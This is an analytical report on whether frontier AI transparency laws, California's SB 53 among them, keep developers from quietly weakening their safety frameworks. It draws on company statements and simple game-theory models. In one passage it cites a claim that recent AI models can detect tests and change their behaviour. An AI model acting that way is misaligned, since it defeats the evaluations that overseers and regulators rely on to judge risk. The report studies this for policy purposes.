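# Do Frontier AI Transparency Laws Stop Developers from Abandoning Their Safety Commitments?

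## Safety frameworks, transparency laws and the problem of erosion

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it will find out whether a model could cause or enable a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. Companies began publishing these documents in 2023. No law required them to, and they could rewrite their own frameworks. Since then, three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require some version of this practice. The state laws are mainly transparency laws. They make developers publish and report on safety measures they choose themselves, without setting the level of safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other supporters argue that such laws stop developers from quietly dropping their safety commitments when competition increases. This argument is hard to test, partly because a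 company can change its published promises without changing its safety work, and can change its safety work without changing its promises.

### What a safety framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one by December 2025. Most of the frameworks start from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm more likely if a model had them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Developers typically run evaluations before release, and often during training, to test whether a model has reached a threshold.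 The better frameworks commit developers to a serious effort to draw out the model's full capabilities, since weak testing will make it look safer than it is.

A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Others govern how people use the model, through filters, monitoring or restricted access. Many frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise that if the safeguards are not ready, the developer will stop training or deployment until they are.

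The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the "if-then" form these promises take. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models had reached such a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

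The frameworks differ in what they cover and in how strong a response they require. All twelve in METR's comparison describe deployment safeguards and eleven cover the security of model weights, but only nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Meta's framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues summarise, called for development to stop at its highest risk level, whereas NVIDIA's called for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. Few frameworks set explicit numerical risk limits like those normal in aviation or nuclear power. Applying a framework therefore involves a good deal of judgement, and a small change of wording can matter.

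### From pledges to statutes

The voluntary phase began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden White House announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight pledges, including security testing before release, protection of unreleased model weights and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The pledges were broad and did not specify what a company would do if a test went badly.

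Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It was modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter requirements than the one below. Anthropic (2023) placed its models at the time on the second level, for systems that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The company also promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level. The idea came from the researcher Paul Christiano and from METR, then called ARC Evals.

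Governments spread the use of safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories would define thresholds at which risks become intolerable and, "in the extreme", would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text allowed that approaches "may evolve", in which case the company would publicly explain its reasons.

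Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's list of developers with a framework. The six missing are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. The list also includes NVIDIA and the start-up Magic, which were not among the sixteen. A company could thus fail to keep the central promise of the Seoul text without facing a legal penalty.

Much of the legislation that followed drew on these documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state proposals failed in the US, while bills closer to existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed one of the more demanding bills in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor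 signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its framework and audit duties begin only in 2028. Of the three state laws, only California's has been in force long enough to have any record, and that record covers less than a year. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a Code of Practice that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show compliance followed in 2025.

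### Commitment devices and the claim under test

A commitment device is an arrangement that people make in advance to penalize themselves if they break a promise. For example, someone who wants to quit smoking might give a friend $500, with instructions to give the money away if the smoker has another cigarette. This works because the smoker expects to be tempted and sets the penalty beforehand. Announcing the plan at dinner is a weaker commitment device, because the only penalty is embarrassment and the other guests may forget.

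Voluntary safety frameworks have bound companies only weakly. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris summit of February 2025, Wildeford acknowledges that a public promise puts a company's reputation at stake, and that courts may come to treat common industry practice as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. But a company can withdraw at any time, for any reason, and faces few immediate consequences unless governments and the public are paying attention. The temptation to withdraw also grows, because safety work takes time and money and a rival that skips it can release sooner.

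This report tests the claim that growing competition will tempt developers to loosen or drop their voluntary safety commitments, which they can do quietly. The claim also holds that a law requiring them to publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose changes to it would deter them enough to keep those commitments in place.

Under a transparency law, the developer still writes most of the terms of its safety commitments. If it can weaken those terms as long as it discloses the change, the law binds it to something, but it isn't obvious to what.

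### What counts as erosion

Erosion here means that a company loosens, drops or fails to follow its safety commitments or practices under competitive pressure. It is hard to identify because outsiders can see that a company has softened the wording of a commitment but can seldom see why.

The most visible form of erosion is a change to the text. In an example from outside the safety frameworks, Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against Project Maven, a military AI project. In early 2025, as Wildeford recounts, it removed the commitment, citing competition and the geopolitical situation. Changes to safety frameworks are usually smaller. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of successive framework versions, counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how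 strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what consequence follows. By that standard, changing "must" to "may" weakens a commitment, and so does removing one named item from a list of things to test.

A company can also leave the text unchanged but not follow it. This is much harder to establish, as the best attempt to check the White House pledges shows. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 signatories' public disclosures, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had done what it said. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, with eleven companies at zero.

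A zero in these results means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Seven of the eight pledges did not oblige anyone to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The White House also set up no mechanism to monitor the pledges. Wang and colleagues measured how far an outsider could confirm compliance, and for about half the indicators an outsider could not confirm it at all. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks also remain limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

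Because of that scarcity, thinner or later disclosure also counts as erosion. The main evidence about a particular model is usually its system card, a report that describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A developer might publish the card weeks after releasing the model, or state a conclusion about a dangerous capability without the test results behind it. Neither necessarily breaks a written promise, and the testing may be as good as ever, but outsiders lose their means of noticing if it isn't. Zhu cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring academic scorecard, as finding that developers' transparency declined after an initial improvement.

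### Weaker text, weaker practice and sensible correction

The text of a safety framework, which is what researchers can read, does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the company. A framework mostly sets minimum standards, and a company that lowers them may continue to work well above them. A company may also move a commitment from the framework to a companion document, which Zhu codes separately as relocation. Or, now that a statute attaches penalties to the framework, the company's lawyers may cut a promise that its engineers still keep.

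A developer's practice can also slip while the text of its commitments stays the same, which may be more worrying. Google's weapons pledge may be an example of this too. In 2021, four years before the pledge was removed, Google took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Wildeford reads this as a sign that the company was already turning back towards national security work. If that reading is right, Google's practice changed before the text did, and anyone who followed only the text would have dated the change to 2025.

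A careful developer ought to loosen some of its commitments. The first RSP described its method as "building the airplane while flying it". It specified safeguards only for current models and the next level up, left the higher levels for later and announced that there would be "course corrections" to the existing ones. One of its triggers for the third level was a 50% success rate on a fixed list of tasks meant to reveal early signs of self-replication. A list like that can easily turn out to measure the wrong thing, and replacing it would be an improvement even if the new test were easier to pass. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) attributes the update to a year's lessons. A rule against all weakening would lock in the mistakes of 2023 and would probably lead developers to promise less in the first place.

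A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy offers a reasonable test for telling correction from erosion, based on whether the reason for relaxing a commitment concerns the risk or the developer's competitors. Anthropic wrote that a model might later move down a safety level if defences against the danger improved, for example against biological or cyber attack. It should not move down because other companies' models already posed the same danger, since that reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom". The test is hard to apply because developers choose which reasons to publish, and a company that has honestly concluded that a safeguard was pointless may also be behind a competitor.

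## What developers and lawmakers said the laws would do

By 2025 Anthropic was asking for a law to back up the kind of promises it had made in its 2023 policy. It argued for one in three statements over six months, each worded differently.

### Anthropic's case, July to December 2025

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025), Anthropic proposed transparency rules that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. The largest developers would publish a safety framework, certify that they were complying with it and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic presented most of these rules as a stopgap. It said agreed safety standards might take years to develop, and in the meantime disclosure would help policymakers decide whether stricter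 rules were needed. Only half a sentence near the end addressed developers abandoning their commitments, arguing that a law would ensure that the disclosures, then voluntary, "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful".

Anthropic introduced the argument about competition when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. Without the bill, Anthropic (2025) warned, labs could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". With it, they would compete on a level playing field "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic warned about cuts to safety programs as well as disclosure, but the level playing field it described involves only disclosure. In its summary of the bill, the link between disclosure and safety is that companies would have to answer publicly for the commitments in their frameworks or pay penalties.

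Anthropic published the best-known version of this claim on 19 December, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the law ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. "These commitments" refers to the "transparency practices" that responsible labs already followed. The claim could mean only that a developer can't quietly stop publishing its framework and system cards, which is close to guaranteed if a law requires publication and someone enforces it. It could also mean that the law protects the safety measures those documents describe, which would matter much more in a race but is much less obvious. The September warning about safety programs suggests that Anthropic meant the broader claim at least some of the time.

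The December post also divided Anthropic's commitments between two documents. A new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic praised the law for holding commitments in place, but it kept its best-known safety promises in the RSP, which it did not offer for legal compliance.

### Three claims in one argument

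Anthropic's argument combines three claims, about its rivals, itself and what outsiders can see. Any one of these could be true even if the others are false.

The "level playing field" in the September endorsement refers to the claim that a company will find it easier to keep its safety commitments if its competitors can't gain an advantage by dropping theirs. But each developer writes its own framework, so two companies can comply fully with the law while one of them promises far less. Both must publish their frameworks and follow them, so the company that promises more must do more to comply.

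Anthropic also claimed that the law would bind Anthropic itself. In December it wrote of the need for transparency from "frontier AI developers like ourselves". Of the claimed effects, this comes closest to an ordinary commitment device, and it could work even if the law bound no rivals. But the law would have to cover the particular promises that the company will later be tempted to break, so the status of the RSP matters.

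The claim about visibility is only that a developer cannot "quietly" weaken a commitment. The developer may still do so in the open, where employees, customers, journalists or legislators might make it regret the decision. This is a weaker assurance than the one Anthropic gave in July, when it wrote that disclosures "could not be withdrawn". Visibility protects very little if nobody reads the revised framework, or if its readers have no influence over the company.

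Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied mainly on the claim about rivals when he spoke to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED for a story published on the day of the endorsement. He said that measuring and disclosing catastrophic risks was "something that Anthropic actually already does", and that other large companies could do it too because Anthropic had done it while profitable and growing fast. This is in slight tension with the warning Anthropic published the same day, because if careful testing is compatible with rapid growth, competition can't be putting much pressure on it. The two statements are consistent if the pressure lies mostly in the future, and Anthropic did write of "growing" incentives. But none of its three statements gives an example of a lab that had already cut back.

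### What California's lawmakers were trying to fix

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, expanded it into a transparency bill on 9 July 2025, two days after Anthropic published its proposal. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, says the bill would write developers' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field" and make the whole industry more accountable. Wiener shared Anthropic's claim about rivals but did not argue that companies with good practices were likely to abandon them.

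California's SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the most relevant one, the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. This finding describes companies that lagged behind. The legislature made no finding that the leaders might retreat under competitive pressure, and it mentioned competition only as one of the things that greater transparency could advance. In the last finding, it stated that it intended "to create more transparency", but that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care".

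Legislative findings don't fully explain why people voted for a bill. One provision of SB 53 also fits the argument about visibility, since it requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Still, a California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states when he signed it on 29 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

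Among people who don't sell AI models, the academics whom Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's more demanding 2024 bill, came closest to making Anthropic's argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June, three weeks before Anthropic's July proposal, acknowledged that competitive pressures may discourage companies from adopting safety frameworks or being open about risks. In such cases, the academics wrote, policy incentives can ensure that developers "create and follow through on stated safety practices".

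That passage comes from a discussion of the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil had projected global warming fairly accurately, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that independent experts should also have been assessing the risks. They drew a similar lesson from tobacco companies, which had confused the public even when good evidence was available. "Transparency alone is insufficient", they wrote, and someone outside the company needs to verify its claims. They did not endorse any particular bill, and they cautioned that AI companies might not share the motives of oil and tobacco firms. Their reasoning supports a law against the erosion of safety commitments, but preferably one with more outside checking than SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they use third-party assessors but does not require them to use any.

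### The objections of 2025

In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He argued that federal evaluators had expertise and access to sensitive information that no state could match. He also warned that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them. OpenAI (2025) added the next day that a patchwork of state laws "could slow innovation without improving safety".

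Lehane treated competition as a reason for California to ask less of developers, not as a reason for a law, as Anthropic did. He did not deny that developers might drop their commitments under pressure.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the critic nomadsvagabonds called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" aimed at the core of SB 53. The criticism has some force when applied to the erosion of safety commitments. OpenAI had entered its agreement with the federal government voluntarily, so a developer that satisfied California by signing something similar would have replaced one voluntary promise with another. The EU Code is a better substitute because a binding law backs it. Lehane's complaint about duplication was also reasonable. SB 53 as enacted makes a limited concession of this kind by letting state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in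 place of California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

Large business and technology groups also opposed the bill, according to a September KQED report that did not name them. Other critics thought the bill required too little. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and for federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce safety standards. The stakes are higher at the federal level because Congress can bar states from passing stricter laws. If it did so in a national disclosure law, that law would set a maximum for regulation as well as a minimum.

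Anthropic's requests when it endorsed SB 53 in September suggest that it wasn't simply seeking the lightest possible law. It described the bill as something to build on, and asked for developers to disclose more about their tests and safeguards and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. Still, Anthropic had given people some reason to suspect that it was supporting a weak law to avoid a strong one. In July it had argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. Amodei told KQED that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 for much the same reason.

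Amodei also seems to have expected the opposite accusation, that Anthropic was trying to burden its rivals. He told KQED that the company did not want to hold back competition, or even to be suspected of it. The accusation would be weak with respect to start-ups, because only developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a framework. It is slightly stronger for other large companies, because a developer that already has a framework and staff to maintain it will comply more cheaply than one that doesn't. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft also had frameworks, so Anthropic can't have gained much over its main competitors.

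### The federal blueprints of 2026

By June 2026 all three leading developers had published plans for federal legislation that went beyond disclosure: Anthropic's "Advanced AI Framework" (2026), OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Each plan kept the published safety framework at its centre, but the developers disagreed about who should check the framework and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

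| Blueprint | Who checks the developer | Control over releases | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An independent evaluator, who publishes a review of the developer's risk report | Government can block or deter dangerous deployments; several designs offered | Stay in force unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan |
| OpenAI | An annual compliance auditor, plus a federal body that evaluates the most capable models before release | Federal body recommends safeguards; the developer decides | Congress overrides those that cover the same risks |
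| Google | Independent auditors, who report confidentially to an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight | Regulator verifies safety practices before release | Federal government leads on national security |

Anthropic moved furthest from its 2025 position. The post introducing its plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so quickly. It did not repeat the warning that labs would dial back their safety programs to compete. But one measure in the plan addresses weakening safeguards more directly than anything in the July 2025 proposal. A developer would have to publish a system card if it deployed a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. This would reveal the weaker safeguards even if the text of the developer's framework stayed the same.

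OpenAI came closer to the original argument, but it didn't predict that developers would go back on their voluntary commitments. It predicted that AI systems capable of speeding up AI research would "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations", and it wrote that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". Its plan would also let a developer release a model without penalty if the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation didn't finish its evaluation on time, a gap that would matter in a race.

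OpenAI became more supportive of the state laws over the summer. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws that together could become a national standard in practice. In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation after cybersecurity incidents at the company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and conceded that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing risk. He also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which overstates its support, given its letter of August 2025.

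Google's plan would require each developer to "publish and adhere to" its own framework. Google argued that the new regulator could address "coordination problems" in the industry, which might include the fear of being undercut by rivals, but it did not develop the point. The plan does least for visibility, because companies could correct problems before auditors finalised their reports, and the public would not see the reports. Walker (2026) described the audits as "voluntary" in the announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, though the white paper allows for compulsory ones later.

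Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It also accused all three companies of having walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. The first criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic. One option in its plan would let a government agency act when a risk assessment or an independent evaluator found that a model, even with its safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic offered this option only for policymakers to consider and did not commit itself to it.

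### What the testimony is worth

The statements made in 2025 were predictions, because SB 53 was not yet in force and nobody could have seen it stop a developer from dropping a commitment. Developers know more than outsiders about the pressures they face, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously. How seriously depends partly on what they stood to lose by speaking, since a statement is stronger evidence if someone who didn't believe it would have kept quiet.

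By that standard, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is fairly weak evidence. The company already published a framework and system cards, and it had described transparency as potentially "low-cost, high-impact" in its response to the draft California report. It did accept some legal exposure, and it was the first large AI company to back a bill that much of its industry opposed. The 2026 plan would burden Anthropic far more if enacted, since it includes penalties tied to global revenue and a government power to block the company's models, but proposing such a plan is much easier than complying with it. In the same month, as ARI recounts, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. A company in that position might well prefer a blocking power with written limits to one without them.

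OpenAI's statements are hard to interpret for a different reason. The 2025 letter asked for lighter obligations, as one would expect from a company whether or not it believed that voluntary commitments were stable. OpenAI's later enthusiasm for regulation may reflect a real change of mind about the risks, but a single federal law that overrode state rules would also simplify its business. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public.

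Anthropic was mostly endorsing what it already did. Its support would be consistent with using the law as a commitment device, which is easy to adopt and constrains a company only later, when it wants to break its promise. But a company that simply liked a law it already satisfied would have said the same things. The difference between these motives would show only when a commitment became hard to keep.

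A selfish motive wouldn't make Anthropic's argument false. If Anthropic backed SB 53 purely to stop rivals from undercutting it, it would still have to believe what the argument claims about them, that they could gain by cutting back on safety and that the law would make that harder. The motive gives more reason to doubt Anthropic's choice of remedy, because a company that wants everyone held to a minimum will naturally prefer a minimum it already meets, and rules it writes for itself over rules written by a regulator.

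Anthropic has some disinterested support on the underlying problem. A California Legislature analysis lists the bill's official sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, none of which develops AI models. Bommasani and colleagues, who had no product to protect, also worried about competitive pressure. But they reasoned by analogy from other industries and doubted that disclosure would be enough without independent verification.

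## When a disclosure law can hold safety practices in place, in theory

Whether a transparency law stops a developer from dropping a safeguard depends on what the developer would gain and lose by dropping it. Outsiders can't measure either very well, but game theory can show how the two interact and when disclosure would be enough to keep the safeguard in place.

Much of the theory of commitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls concluding that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, an army can convince its enemy that it will fight by burning the bridge it would need to retreat, but only if it can't quickly rebuild the bridge and the enemy can see that it is gone. A transparency law meets only the second condition, because it makes a developer's safety framework visible but leaves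 the developer free to rewrite it.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a costly safeguard, such as an extra month of testing before release. Each can keep it or loosen it. The payoffs below show what the companies get, in arbitrary units, and leave out harm to other people.

### When loosening always pays

In the first game, a developer does best if it loosens while its rival keeps. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

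| | B keeps | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A loosens | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safety practices, A gets 4 by loosening its own and 3 by keeping them. If B loosens, A gets 1 by loosening and 0 by keeping. A therefore gains 1 by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both loosen and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their practices. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and information about the rival doesn't help, because A would loosen even if it were certain that B would keep its practices.

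A penalty can help if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that someone detects the breach, is large enough. If the fine is 20 and the chance is one in ten, the expected penalty is 2. A developer that loosens alone then expects 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping. If its rival loosens too, it expects 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by keeping. An expected penalty of at least 1 makes keeping a best reply to either move, though at exactly 1 the developer is indifferent.

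The chance of detection matters as much as the fine. If that chance falls to one in a hundred, the same fine gives an expected penalty of only 0.2, and both developers loosen their safety practices again. Low odds of detection could become a serious problem for AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure loses its force when overseers can't evaluate what they oversee, and notes that recent models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. A regulator who can't tell a good evaluation from a poor one will rarely catch a developer that has skimped on its evaluations.

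Drug companies also profit from getting to market quickly, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest that regulation, liability and customers have together made unsafe products expensive enough to prevent such a race. The comparison only partly supports transparency laws, since drug regulators set safety standards themselves.

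Safety is a matter of degree, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it that way. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose capabilities also range from 0 to 1, and each team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

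The less expected result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams can see each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This is a concern for transparency laws, since system cards make capabilities public. However, the teams in this model choose their safety levels once and can't react to what a rival does later.

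### Loosening in the open

In the first game, a developer faces a penalty if it loosens a safeguard while claiming to keep it. It can also loosen the safeguard lawfully by publishing a revised framework, which avoids the fine but may damage its reputation. Let r be this reputational damage and F the expected penalty for loosening quietly.

A developer that wants to loosen will choose whichever route costs less. It will therefore loosen whenever its gain exceeds the smaller of r and F. In the first game the gain is 1, which gives results like these:

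| Reputational cost (r) | Expected penalty (F) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Loosens quietly |
| 0.3 | 2 | Loosens openly |
| 0.3 | 20 | Loosens openly |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Loosens quietly |
| 1.5 | 2 | Keeps |

When r is 0.3, raising the expected penalty from 2 to 20 has no effect, because the developer has already stopped cheating and started publishing revisions. Critics who point to the size of the fines (California's law caps them at $1 million per violation) may therefore be focusing on the wrong factor. Once the fine is large enough to make quiet cheating unattractive, only the reputational cost affects what the developer does.

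The law's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. A developer that quietly loosened a voluntary commitment already ran some risk that a journalist or an employee would expose it. If the developer's expected loss from exposure was 0.2 and the smaller of r and F is 0.8, the law raises the expected loss from loosening by 0.6. The law adds most where people would object to a change but would otherwise not have noticed it, and little where outsiders were already watching closely or nobody cares.

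The reputational damage, r, probably also depends on what rivals have done. The first developer to drop a safeguard may attract a lot of criticism, while the second can point to the first. Suppose r is 1.5 for a developer that loosens alone and 0.5 for one whose rival has loosened too, and F is high enough to rule out cheating. A developer that loosens alone then gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping. But if its rival has already loosened, it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by loosening too and 0 by keeping. Each developer now does best by matching the other, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

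### When each developer wants to match its rival

Game theorists call this kind of situation an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It can also arise without any penalty or bad publicity, if a developer simply does better when both keep than when it loosens alone. This might be true if customers value safety, or if an accident at one company would hurt the whole industry. The second game has these payoffs:

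| | B keeps | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A loosens | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to keep its safety practices, A should keep its own and get 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to loosen them, A should loosen too and get 1 instead of 0. A's best choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to B keeping its practices.

According to Askell and colleagues, a developer should cooperate if it expects to do better on average by cooperating, given how likely its rival is to cooperate. Here, if the rival keeps its commitments with probability p, keeping is worth 4p on average and loosening is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Keeping is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2p + 1, or p ≥ ½, so a developer should keep its commitments if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping is worth 3p and loosening is worth 3p + 1,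 so loosening is better however likely the rival is to keep.

Disclosure alone can therefore be enough in the second game if it raises each developer's confidence from below one half to above it. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that favour cooperation. The others are large gains when everyone cooperates, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that defects alone, and large losses when everyone defects. Fines and liability mainly affect the last two. Openness can build trust, and Askell and colleagues suggest that developers become more open gradually so that nobody risks much at any one step.

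Developers could announce that they intend to keep their safeguards, but such announcements aren't fully convincing. In the second game, if A loosens its safeguards, it gets 3 when B keeps its own and 1 when B doesn't. A therefore has a reason to reassure B even if it plans to loosen. A law that punishes false statements about safety makes the reassurance more believable, so the expected penalty matters even when a developer doesn't need to be forced to keep its safeguards.

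The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that they will all keep their safety commitments. Suppose there are four rivals, and any one of them could spoil the outcome by loosening its commitments. The developer then needs even odds that all four will keep theirs. If the rivals decide independently, it has to be about 84% confident in each of them. Vague frameworks make this confidence harder to reach. Askell and colleagues point out that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and rivals won't know when to respond.

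Developers might prefer to make an agreement directly, for example to pause together if a test reveals a certain danger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust action may deter them, even when an agreement would clearly be beneficial and the legal fear is mistaken. A statute that makes every large developer publish its safety framework partly avoids this difficulty, because the companies can watch one another without making an agreement.

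The idea that visible commitments help has some experimental support. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes games in which players choose computer programs to act for them, and the programs have partial information about each other. Cooperation increased as the programs became more transparent. But these were toy programs, and each player was bound by its choice, whereas a company can edit its safety framework.

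### Which game fits frontier AI

Public statements don't show which game developers are playing. In July 2026, after a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing support for slower development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace their progress, and Leo Gao, a researcher there, said they must coordinate to slow down. But people would say this in either game, because in both games the two companies do better if both keep their safety practices than if both loosen them. Telling the games apart requires knowing whether a developer would still loosen its practices if it were sure that its rivals would keep theirs, and no developer has much reason to answer that honestly.

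The answer probably differs between safeguards. A company benefits from protecting its model weights from thieves. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had tested its models carefully while growing fast, which suggests that testing need not slow a company's growth much. Failures can also hurt the developer. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. Developers deciding whether to adopt safeguards like these are plausibly in an assurance game. A pause commitment is different, because a developer that stops training while a close rival continues could lose its lead. Even then, Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first isn't always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

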